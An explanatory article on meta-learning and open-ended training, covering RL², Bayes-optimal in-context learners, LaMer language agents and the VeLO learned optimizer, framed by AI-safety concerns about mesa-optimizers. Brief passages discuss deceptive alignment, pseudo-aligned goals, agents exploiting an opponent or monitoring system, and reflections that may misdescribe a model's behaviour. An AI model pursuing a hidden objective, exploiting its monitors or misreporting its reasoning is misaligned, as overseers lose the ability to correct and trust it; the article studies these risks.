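# Meta-learning and open-ended training as ways to produce general learners

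## What it means to train a learner

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a system on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In ordinary machine learning, a person writes the learning algorithm and runs it on a large amount of data from one task to get a model for that task. In meta-learning, training also produces part or all of the learning algorithm. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) illustrate the difference with animal photographs in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. A standard classifier needs many labelled photographs of cats and dogs, and can then classify only those two animals. A meta-learner trains on many related problems of this kind, with a few photographs for each. The aim is for it to then tell cats from horses after a handful of examples.

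Open-ended training, which is often combined with meta-learning, keeps generating new tasks and has no fixed final task. Researchers hope that these methods will produce general learners, systems that can learn tasks absent from their training. AI safety researchers follow this work for a different reason: nobody wrote the algorithm that a trained learner runs, so its developers cannot tell from the code how it works or what it aims at.

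### Reinforcement learning, return and regret

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning. An agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action, and gets a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The return is the sum of rewards over one run of the task, called an episode. Researchers commonly give later rewards less weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step.

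Returns are hard to compare across tasks, because some tasks offer more reward than others. Regret corrects for this by measuring how far a policy's return falls short of the best return possible on the same task. Many training environments are adjustable, and one particular configuration, such as one maze layout, is a level. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) the regret of a policy π on a level θ is

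Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected return and π* is the best policy for that level. An agent that earns 3 points in a maze where 3 is the maximum has zero regret, and one that earns 30 where 100 are possible has a regret of 70. The awkward part is π*. For most interesting environments nobody knows the best policy, so researchers have to estimate regret by indirect means.

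### The outer loop and the inner loop

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the combination of meta-learning and reinforcement learning as two nested loops. The inner loop is the system's fast learning on one task. The outer loop is the slow training that adjusts the system to improve the inner loop. Each round of training starts with a task drawn at random from the task distribution, which is the set of training tasks together with how often each comes up. The inner loop runs on that task, often for several episodes, and collects some total return. The outer loop then changes the system's parameters to raise such totals. If the outer loop ignores the first few episodes on each task, the system can take more risks while exploring than if every episode counts.

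A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines, each of which pays 1 with a fixed probability unknown to the player and 0 otherwise. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, whose internal memory carries over from one step to the next, on 20,000 such bandits. For each bandit they drew two new probabilities between 0 and 1, reset the memory, and gave the network 100 pulls. At every pull the network received its last choice, the resulting reward and the pull number, and it output its next choice. The outer loop was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the network's weights to increase total reward.

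Wang and colleagues then froze the network's weights by setting the learning rate to zero, and gave it 300 new bandits. It still adapted to each one. Since the weights could not change, the network must have adapted by storing information about each bandit in its memory. This process is the inner loop. Without the reward as an input, the network performed at chance level.

Wang and colleagues scored the network by cumulative regret, which is the gap between the better arm's payout probability and the chosen arm's, summed over the 100 pulls. If the arms pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5. A player who picks at random ends with a regret of about 25, and one who pulls the worse arm only ten times ends with 5. By this measure the network did better than two well-known hand-written methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, and worse than Gittins indices, a method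 with optimality guarantees for this kind of problem. The comparison is somewhat biased in the network's favor because its curve averages the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, though Wang and colleagues picked those five on separate test bandits. Training for reward is equivalent to training for low regret here, because the best arm's payout does not depend on what the network does. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) note the same equivalence in *RL²* for their closely related method.

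Training on bandit tasks does not always produce a learner. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), some networks trained on two-armed bandits learned to explore, while others followed a hard-coded strategy of always choosing the arm with the fixed reward. The outcome depended on the task conditions, and the theoretically optimal strategy varied with them in the same way. An outer loop can therefore be expected to find a learning procedure where learning improves reward, but elsewhere it may find only a fixed behavior.

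Meta-learning needs far more training data than standard learning, as Beck and colleagues point out, and the algorithm it produces may work less well outside the tasks used to train it. It also still requires human effort, though much of that effort moves from writing the algorithm to building the training environments.

Open-ended training tries to automate some of that work too. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended, for a given observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. Novel means that less predictable products keep coming, and learnable means that seeing more of the past ones makes later ones easier to predict. In practice, open-endedness is a matter of degree. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA, a DeepMind agent with 25 billion possible task variants to train on, was open-ended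 for about a month before the novelty began to level off. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

### Three things called a learned optimizer

The phrase "learned optimizer" can refer to three different products of training, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

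An in-context learner, such as the bandit network, is a network that improves on a new task through its memory or activations while its weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues stress that the network's inner learning procedure can differ from the algorithm that trained it, both in how fast it learns and in how it explores.

A learned weight optimizer is a network explicitly trained to update the weights of another network. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction to change that weight to reduce the error, and a hand-written rule such as Adam turns the gradients into actual changes. The learned optimizer replaces that rule. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the optimizer among the components of deep learning that researchers have successfully meta-learned, citing Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016).

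*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition. A network would meet it if, for instance, it predicted the outcomes of several plans and picked the plan with the best predicted outcome. Because the definition concerns internal structure, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimizer. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the cap's designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

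Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization. In meta-optimization, designers train a system for the task of optimizing other systems, as with a learned weight optimizer. Mesa-optimization can happen on any task, whenever training produces a model that searches because searching helps with the task. They say they are not concerned with the products of meta-optimization, yet in reviewing related work they single out RL² and the bandit paper as the sort of research that "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research".

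The two statements are consistent. Researchers gave RL² and the bandit network tasks such as slot machines and mazes, and relied on training to produce an internal procedure for learning them. However, Hubinger and colleagues are repeating those researchers' claim that training produced such a procedure, and did not check it themselves.

Whether a network of this kind is a mesa-optimizer remained in dispute, including in the comments on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a long-running topic. One commenter observed that a very crude rule could handle a similar task with two images by usually picking the image with the best rewards over the last ten steps and otherwise picking at random. This rule involves no comparison of options against an objective. Another commenter replied that researchers in the field usually argue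 for something richer, a running summary of the evidence that approximates Bayesian inference. Even then, a fairly simple rule could use that summary to choose an image, so the network would still not need to search in the sense of the 2019 definition.

Suppose training produced a chess network that chose every move by searching through possible continuations and retained nothing from one move to the next. That network would be a mesa-optimizer but not an in-context learner.

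### The outer objective and the inner objective

The outer objective is the score by which the outer loop selects. Alignment writers call it the base objective, and meta-learning researchers call it the meta-objective. The inner objective, or mesa-objective, is the one the trained system pursues, if it has one. Programmers specify the outer objective directly, but the inner objective is whatever objective arose in training and coincided with good scores.

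Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the possible mismatch with an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in these mazes, so more training in them would not help distinguish the two goals. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, as its makers intended. It may instead navigate competently to the red objects, keeping its skill but not pursuing the intended goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. It may also get lost, which is a failure of competence.

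The maze is a thought experiment, and no agent was trained in it. It also doesn't specify how an agent that heads for red things works internally. An agent with a learned reflex of turning towards red would end up in the same places as one that represents "reach something red" as an objective and plans accordingly. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour, from the one it uses in its search. They also acknowledge that they are assuming search is enough to give a system a coherent objective.

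The inner alignment problem is the problem of closing the gap between the outer and inner objectives. The outer alignment problem concerns an earlier gap, between what the programmers wanted and the score they wrote down. An agent that learns to seek red even though its makers rewarded the right thing is a case of the inner problem. A more troubling case is deceptive alignment, in which a system does well on the outer objective only as a means to some other end.

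### Likelihood and control

This research matters for AI safety because it bears on how likely learned optimization is to arise when nobody intends it, and on how controllable it would be.

Deliberate attempts to train a learner help show how likely one is to arise by accident, because they show whether training can produce a learner and how much help it needs. An accidental learner looks improbable if researchers had to arrange the tasks, architecture and rewards with great care, and much less so if a few common ingredients were enough. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, which relays an interview with the DeepMind neuroscientist and co-author of the bandit paper, lists the ingredients as memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks. By this account, his group noticed a meta-learning algorithm without having tried to design one. A commenter,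 Rohin, objected that the result was basic theory. He argued that an agent that cannot see which bandit it faces has to base its choices on what has happened so far, so any good policy will "learn" in that sense. He seems to be right, and if so, unplanned in-context learning is unsurprising wherever tasks reward it. The result is much weaker evidence about mesa-optimizers because, as another commenter noted, it reveals nothing about the network's internal structure.

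The evidence also has a more general limitation, which is that producing a result deliberately does not show that it would arise without that effort. Wang and colleagues supplied the reward as an input, chose a well-structured family of tasks, and trained the network on nothing else. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected that inducing mesa-optimization in a system of that time would likely require an artificial setup designed for the purpose. Failed attempts are also weak evidence, since a large network may search even if a small one does not. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show abilities that researchers used to engineer through special training schemes. They add that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to judge how far these abilities amount to meta-learning.

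For control, the advantage of training a learner deliberately is that its developers know it is a learner. They wrote the outer objective and chose the tasks, so they can freeze the weights, remove the reward input or repaint the doors, and then compare what the system does with what they intended. They can also test safeguards on it, whereas the developers of an unplanned learner might not know there was anything to test. But a safeguard that worked on the bandit network, which had a memory of 48 units, could still fail on a larger system with far more capacity for objectives its developers did not foresee.

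## Training a network that learns without changing its weights

Duan and colleagues developed RL² in parallel with Wang and colleagues' bandit network, and both methods train an in-context learner in nearly the same way. RL² is easier to follow step by step because its procedure separates a task from the individual attempts at it.

### The RL² procedure

The tasks are Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP specifies a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The designers choose a distribution over MDPs, and they only need to be able to draw samples from it. Training goes as follows:

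1. Draw one MDP from the distribution and reset the network's memory.
2. Run an episode. At every step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action, and a termination flag, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. It outputs a probability for each possible next action.
3. When the episode ends, start another one in the same MDP and keep the memory.
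4. After a fixed number of episodes, which together make up a trial, wipe the memory and draw a new MDP.
5. After a batch of trials, adjust the weights to raise the total discounted reward per trial.

The network receives the same inputs as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward shows how good the last action was, and the termination flag lets the network tell a jump back to the start from a result of its own move. Because its memory lasts from one episode to the next, the network can use what it found in its first attempt at a maze during its second. Wiping the memory between MDPs prevents facts about an old maze from carrying over to a new one.

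The network is a gated recurrent unit, a common recurrent design, and the outer loop uses trust region policy optimization, an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that reset part of their memory at each new episode, but found no improvement.

### Why the objective favors exploration

RL² gives the network an incentive to explore by scoring it on the whole trial, without any explicit exploration rule. The network starts each trial with no information about which MDP it is in, and different MDPs call for different actions, so a policy that spends some early steps identifying the MDP can get more reward later.

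One of Wang and colleagues' experiments makes the trade-off easy to calculate. They trained a network on bandits with eleven arms and five pulls. Of the first ten arms, one paid 5 and the other nine paid 1, and the position of the good arm changed from bandit to bandit. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm was good, so a payout of 0.2 meant arm two. On the first pull, an ordinary arm is worth 1.4 on average and the eleventh arm only 0.55. If the score covered a single pull, an agent should never pull the eleventh arm. But over five pulls, an agent that starts with the eleventh arm and then pulls the good arm four times collects 20.55 on average. An agent that tries the ordinary arms one by one, and stays with the good arm if it finds it, averages 11.

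The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the good arm. Thompson sampling did not do this, even when given the true distribution of bandits. It draws a plausible payout for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so it never chooses an arm purely for information.

The objective makes exploration worthwhile only when the information gained can increase reward later in the same trial. On the fifth pull, for instance, no later pull remains in which to use it. Even when exploration is worthwhile, the outer loop may not find a policy that explores.

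### How well the learned algorithms perform

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on the same kind of bandit as Wang and colleagues used, but with more arms, and averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits. They compared RL² with Thompson sampling; UCB1, which favors arms it has rarely pulled; and the Gittins index, which scores each arm by its long-run value, including the value of learning more about it.

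| Setting | RL² | Gittins index | UCB1 | Thompson sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 83.5 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 49.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 438.9 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 249.6 |

The Gittins index is optimal for an endless sequence of discounted pulls, but these bandits ended after 100 pulls and Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index, so RL² did not beat an optimal method in the first row. The results suggest that the trained network roughly matched good hand-written algorithms on the smaller problem. On the larger one, it covered about 88% of the distance between random play and the Gittins index.

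That shortfall could have arisen because 256 memory units were too few to run a better strategy or because the outer loop failed to find one. Duan and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture to imitate recorded runs of the Gittins method, and it performed as well as Gittins on new bandits. The network could therefore run the better strategy, and the outer reinforcement learning algorithm was the bottleneck. This matters for judging how likely learned optimization is, because when a given network fails to become a good learner, the cause may only be a weak outer loop.

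The bandit tasks have no changing states, so Duan and colleagues also generated random MDPs with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode. With ten episodes per trial, RL² earned a reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. It was still slightly ahead at 50 episodes, with 936.1 against 930.7. At 100 episodes, it earned 1,913.7 and four hand-designed methods did better, the best of them earning 1,973.9.

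In ten episodes, an agent takes only 100 steps, far too few to build a good model of an MDP with 50 state-action pairs. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well with ten episodes because it was trained for that short horizon and so began exploiting what it knew sooner than the other algorithms. They think its performance declined over longer trials because the outer loop had a harder problem to solve.

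Their last test used mazes seen in first person, as in a video game. The agent earned 1 for reaching a target and lost 0.04 per step, and it had two episodes in each maze. In the best training run, successful routes took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the agent was using what it had found. But it sometimes lost track of the target and searched again. Performance also varied greatly with the random initial weights.

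Wang and colleagues' results also depended on luck. They adapted a classic experiment on monkeys, in which two unfamiliar objects appear repeatedly and the same one always hides the food. Their agent saw two new photographs in each episode, and selecting the same one always earned a reward. The successful networks chose correctly from the second trial onward, even with photographs absent from training. But only 43% of random initializations reached this level with the best settings, and only 26% did with a simpler network. The failed runs also had memory, reward and a series of related tasks.

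### Why training approximates Bayesian reasoning

A policy is Bayes-optimal for a task distribution if it earns the highest expected return possible for an agent that knows how common each task is but not which one it faces. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that training across tasks pushes a network with memory towards this policy, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

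Consider two-armed bandits of two types. In half of them the left arm pays with probability 0.9 and the right with 0.1, and in the other half these values are swapped. Suppose the network pulls the left arm first in 1,000 training bandits. In the 500 where left is the good arm, it pays about 450 times, and in the other 500 it pays about 50 times. The network never receives the bandit's type. All it has in memory is that the left arm paid, and 450 of the 500 bandits with that history have a good left arm. Across those bandits the left arm will pay on the next pull with probability

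0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the network's job is to predict the next payout, 0.82 is the prediction with the lowest average error. Bayes' rule gives the same belief that left is the good arm:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A second payout from the left arm would raise this belief to about 0.99, and a failure would return it to 0.5. The training data have done the Bayesian filtering already, because tasks turn up after a given history as often as Bayes' rule implies. In general the best prediction of the next observation x, after a history h, is

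P(x | h) = Σ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h),

where the sum runs over all tasks θ. It is the average of what each task would predict, weighted by how probable that task is given the history. The network fits the left-hand side directly and never has to compute the sum.

Training is harder when the agent must choose actions, because its choices determine what it observes. Training therefore has to improve the policy and learn its consequences at the same time. The target has the same form. After each history, the agent should take the action with the highest expected remaining reward, averaged over the tasks that could have produced that history.

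The network can do this with a summary of the past. For coins whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best predicted probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one flip that lands heads. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads can share one memory state. When Ortega and colleagues trained a 20-unit network on such coins and plotted its memory, the pattern closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

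Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument more widely, on ten prediction tasks and four kinds of two-armed bandit with known optimal solutions. They trained ten networks per task. The networks differed from one another early in training, but they converged on behaviour almost indistinguishable from the optimal agent's, without needing to search over plans. Their memory states also largely matched the Bayesian summaries, although the networks seemed to keep some unnecessary detail, such as the order of coin flips.

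According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the argument holds only if the model is expressive enough and training can find the global optimum. RL² on 50-armed bandits met the first condition but not the second. Mikulik and colleagues confirmed the theory on tasks only 20 steps long, and they note that either condition may fail on more complex tasks. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) likewise treats it as an important question whether trained networks can approach the Bayesian solution at all, or mostly settle into suboptimal strategies that Bayesian theory describes poorly.

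Ortega and colleagues also argue that meta-learning can arise without a designed set of tasks. If a predictor with a finite number of memory states trains on one endless stream of data, at least one of those states must recur indefinitely. Each recurrence marks the start of a new stretch of data, and the process that generates the data may be in a different condition each time. This is much like starting a new task with the same initial memory. They warn that developers cannot easily control what such a system learns to learn. The argument makes unplanned in-context learning more plausible, but it shows only that suitable conditions can occur, not how capable the resulting learner would be.

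### What happens outside the task distribution

The task distribution acts as the trained network's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. "Bayes-optimal" therefore means optimal relative to that prior, and even a perfect Bayesian agent can be confidently wrong if its prior does not match the tasks it faces.

An agent that is optimal for bandits with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 cannot learn that both arms are bad, because its prior gives that possibility a probability of zero. If both arms actually pay with probability 0.2 and the left arm fails three times in a row, the agent's belief that the right arm is the good one rises to about 0.999. Three failures on the right arm then bring the belief back to 0.5, and the agent can go back and forth like this indefinitely.

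Wang and colleagues measured this kind of effect by training networks on one set of bandits and testing them on others. In some sets, the two arms' payout probabilities always added up to 1, so each arm carried information about the other. In another set, the probabilities were independent. Training on linked arms hurt performance on independent ones. On linked bandits, networks trained on linked arms did better than networks trained only on independent arms, which had not learned to use the connection.

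Some mismatches between training and testing were harmless. Networks trained on payouts of 0.25 and 0.75 did about as well on the harder pair of 0.4 and 0.6 as networks trained on that pair. Networks trained only on the harder pair, however, generalized relatively poorly to easier bandits. In the successful transfers, the payouts changed but the link between the arms stayed the same.

A more basic difficulty is that the network may meet combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training. The optimality argument doesn't cover these cases, and Ortega and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how the network happens to generalize. The RL² maze agent coped fairly well. Duan and colleagues trained it on mazes five cells wide and tested it on mazes nine cells wide, where it still reached the target about 96% of the time. Its ability to learn from having found the target declined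 more, since its second route was no longer than its first in only 71% of the large mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones.

Developers control the learner's prior by choosing its training tasks, so they are also responsible for what those tasks leave out. The learner has no reason to prepare for a situation that they omit. Ortega and colleagues add that training on average reward produces strategies that are indifferent to risk. An agent trained in an imperfect simulator ought to explore the real world cautiously, but this training doesn't reward caution for its own sake. They suggest changing how often each task appears according to how the agent performs, which can make the learned strategy more sensitive to risk.

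### From recurrent networks to large in-context learners

Researchers now usually call these methods in-context reinforcement learning, and they often use transformers, the architecture behind large language models, in place of small recurrent networks. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the training methods into two classes. In reinforcement pretraining, which includes RL², the network is trained to maximize return over many tasks and has to develop its own learning procedure. In supervised pretraining, the network is trained to imitate data, such as the output of an existing reinforcement learning algorithm.

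Researchers have not settled how far such systems generalize, or why. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the early agents did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. In effect, they worked out which training task the new one resembled and acted accordingly, much as the Bayesian account would predict. The survey reports that later systems, of which AdA is one of the best known, generalize better, and it lists the reason as an open problem.

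*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the stronger argument that a frozen network which keeps improving on a task very different from its training tasks cannot be relying on memorized solutions, so its computation must include some reinforcement learning process. Such improvement is evidence against pure memorization, but a rule as crude as the one suggested for the two-image task could also produce it. The conclusion therefore depends on what counts as a reinforcement learning process.

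In *Vintix II*, one of the larger attempts, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent on hundreds of tasks from many domains and report clear gains on held-out tasks. They extended the Decision Pre-Trained Transformer, a method that had worked in simplified settings but had not been shown to scale. The resulting agent can be interpreted as doing Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling). If that interpretation holds, it differs from RL², which is trained on return over the whole trial. Ortega and colleagues show that training on return in this way aims at the Bayes-optimal policy, whereas training a network to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task produces Thompson sampling. In the eleven-armed bandit, only training on return gave an agent a reason to give up immediate reward for information.

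*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* observes that researchers have overlooked the safety of this generalization. An agent that adapts well to an unfamiliar task may still do damage while learning how the task works.

### Language-model agents that learn over several attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the RL² idea to Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. Its method, LaMer, lets the model attempt the same task up to three times from the same starting point, stopping once it succeeds. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The reflection and the record of the failed attempt stay in the model's context, the text it receives as input, and replace RL²'s hidden memory. The weights do not change between attempts.

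The outer loop scores the whole trial. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns of the three episodes, the default objective is the expected value of

g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃.

If the factor were 0 instead of 0.6, only the first attempt would count and there would be no reason to gather information for later ones. A factor closer to 1 gives more weight to later attempts and so encourages early exploration. The reward from each episode also trains the reflection that preceded it.

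Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with standard reinforcement learning, in which the model makes each attempt independently. Both methods used 24 episodes per task for each update. The table gives percentage success rates within one, two and three attempts. GiGPO was the strongest of the standard methods. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, MineSweeper is a game about finding hidden mines, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

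| Environment | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than standard reinforcement learning on the first attempt but much better by the third. The eleven-armed bandit showed the same early loss and later gain, and both of these environments hide information that the agent has to uncover. Standard reinforcement learning hardly improved with extra attempts. Prompting the untrained model to reflect on its failures also helped little, raising success in MineSweeper from 5.5% to only 9.8% over three attempts. In these experiments, the model learned much from failed attempts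 only when the researchers trained it to do so, although a 4-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about what much larger models do without such training.

To test generalization, Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of household task in a text-based simulator and held out two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for standard reinforcement learning. On tasks with two objects to put away, it succeeded on 50.2%, compared with 36.0%. The unseen tasks closely resembled the seen ones, however, because the training set included heating an object and putting it somewhere. Both methods got worse as the researchers added boxes to Sokoban or mines to MineSweeper, but at the hardest settings LaMer still led by about 10 percentage points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. Training LaMer took about twice as long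 as the standard method because the episodes in a trial have to run one after another.

*MAGE* (2026) extends multi-episode training to games with other agents, where the agent must explore its opponent's behaviour. It keeps past episodes and reflections in the context and trains against a varied population of agents. It reports better exploration and exploitation than the baselines, and strong performance against unfamiliar opponents. This skill at discovering and exploiting an opponent's habits would be a concern if the agent applied it to a person or a monitoring system.

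Language-model agents may be easier to control in one respect, because part of their inner loop is in plain text. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the reflections in the context and dropped the records of earlier episodes, success within three attempts rose from 74.4% to 80.5% in MineSweeper and from 89.1% to 92.8% in Webshop. With only the records, it was 69.5% and 89.3%. Much of what the agent carries from one attempt to the next can therefore fit into notes that a developer can read, edit or delete, which is hardly possible with the 256 numbers in an RL² network's memory. However, the notes may be incomplete or inaccurate, because training rewards a reflection for the success of the next attempt and does not separately reward it for describing truthfully what the model is doing.

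## Training the rule that updates another network

An RL² network keeps its weights fixed and learns through its memory. Other researchers have trained systems that change the weights of a second network, which acquires the skill. Some are learned optimizers, and others replace the part of reinforcement learning that determines what an agent should learn from its experience. Training either kind takes a lot of computation, because each test of the rule requires training a network with it.

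### Replacing the formula with a network

Training changes every weight of a network a little at each step. In plain gradient descent the change is

new weight = old weight − αg,

where g is the gradient for that weight and α is the step size, also called the learning rate. If g is 2 and α is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Adam and its relatives replace αg with a more elaborate formula that uses running averages of past gradients.

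A learned weight optimizer replaces αg with the output of a neural network. Besides the gradient, this network can receive the weight's current value, averages of past gradients or the current loss, which is the error that training is meant to reduce. The outer loop adjusts the optimizer's own weights so that the networks the optimizer trains reach a low loss.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back to 1992 and credits Andrychowicz and colleagues with reviving it in 2016. The 2016 optimizer was a recurrent network, and the outer loop trained it by backpropagating through the optimization procedure, which means calculating how a small change to the optimizer would have affected the later steps of a training run. Such optimizers usually apply the same small computation to every weight, so one optimizer can train networks of any size.

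Backpropagating through a long training run often makes the outer training unstable. A slightly different update at step 10 can lead to a very different network at step 10,000, so the gradients vary wildly.

### How VeLO works

VeLO was Google's attempt to train a general-purpose optimizer by scaling up. An optimizer has to produce an update for every weight at every step, and a network may have 100 million weights, so the part that computes the updates must be tiny. In VeLO, that part is a network with two hidden layers of four units each.

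The larger part is an LSTM, a common recurrent network, with 512 units. One copy runs for each weight tensor, a block of weights such as the matrix that connects two layers. Each copy receives the training loss, the fraction of the run completed, and summary statistics about its tensor. It then outputs the weights of the tiny network for that tensor, so each layer gets its own update rule, and the rule can change as training proceeds. The copies also share a signal that lets them coordinate.

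Metz and colleagues trained VeLO with evolution strategies, a method that avoids backpropagating through the run:

1. Draw a task by picking a type of network, a dataset, a loss function and a size. The types included image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimizers.
2. Add a small random change ε to VeLO's weights θ and train the task's network from start to finish. Then do the same with ε subtracted.
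3. Compare the two final training losses, L(θ + ε) and L(θ − ε), and estimate the gradient as ε × [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] / 2σ², where σ is the typical size of the random changes.
4. Average such estimates over many tasks and adjust θ to lower the loss.

Suppose VeLO had a single weight, σ and ε were both 0.1, and the two final losses were 2.0 and 2.2. The estimate would be 0.1 × (−0.2) / 0.02 = −1, so the outer loop should raise the weight. This comparison of final losses is robust, but every estimate requires complete training runs. Each update to VeLO used between 10,000 and 40,000 tasks. The process took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

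The user has to tell VeLO in advance how many steps the run will last. The outer loop scored only the final loss, so VeLO was not trained to make steady progress. Metz and colleagues saw the loss level off or even rise in the middle of some runs, and in their tests it fell sharply just before the specified end. VeLO also learned to increase its step sizes early in a run and reduce them later, as engineers commonly do. Within a single task, its step sizes for different tensors could differ by up to six orders of magnitude, a wider spread than any of the hand-designed optimizers they examined produced.

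### VeLO's results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam on VeLOdrome, a benchmark they built from 83 fairly small tasks, using the best of 15 learning rates for Adam. They counted the steps Adam needed to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on every task, more than 4 times faster on about half of them, and more than 16 times faster on over 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, one run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam.

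These are large gains, but the VeLOdrome tasks resemble the ones VeLO trained on. Step counts also exclude the extra time each VeLO step can take.

VeLO did less well on tasks further from its training. It matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group. But on a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged until Metz and colleagues added weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. VeLO fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it lost to an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. Its performance also declined as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its training.

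VeLO was not trained on reinforcement learning tasks, and it did poorly when used to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. With one reinforcement learning method, the ant walked but earned much less reward than when trained with Adam, and with another it learned only to stand still.

VeLO also had trouble resuming a run that had ended. Every training task had started from random weights, so it had never had to improve a network that was already trained. When Metz and colleagues compared ways to extend a run, continuing past the specified end gave the worst result in 52% of cases. The training tasks seem to act as a prior here, as they do in RL², since VeLO handled the kinds of run it was trained on and often failed on others.

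### The independent re-evaluation

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads: image classification, medical image reconstruction, and predictions about molecules and about ad clicks. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, all at default settings.

The main test measured how quickly each optimizer reached a fixed target. A score of 1 means an optimizer was the fastest on every workload. The training columns cover performance on the training data, and the validation columns cover performance on new data of the same kind.

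| Optimizer | Training, by time | Training, by steps | Validation, by time | Validation, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The other two optimizers, both simple forms of gradient descent with momentum, scored 0 throughout. In the timed test, Adam reached all four training targets. VeLO reached only the one for molecules, even though the outer loop had selected it for low training loss.

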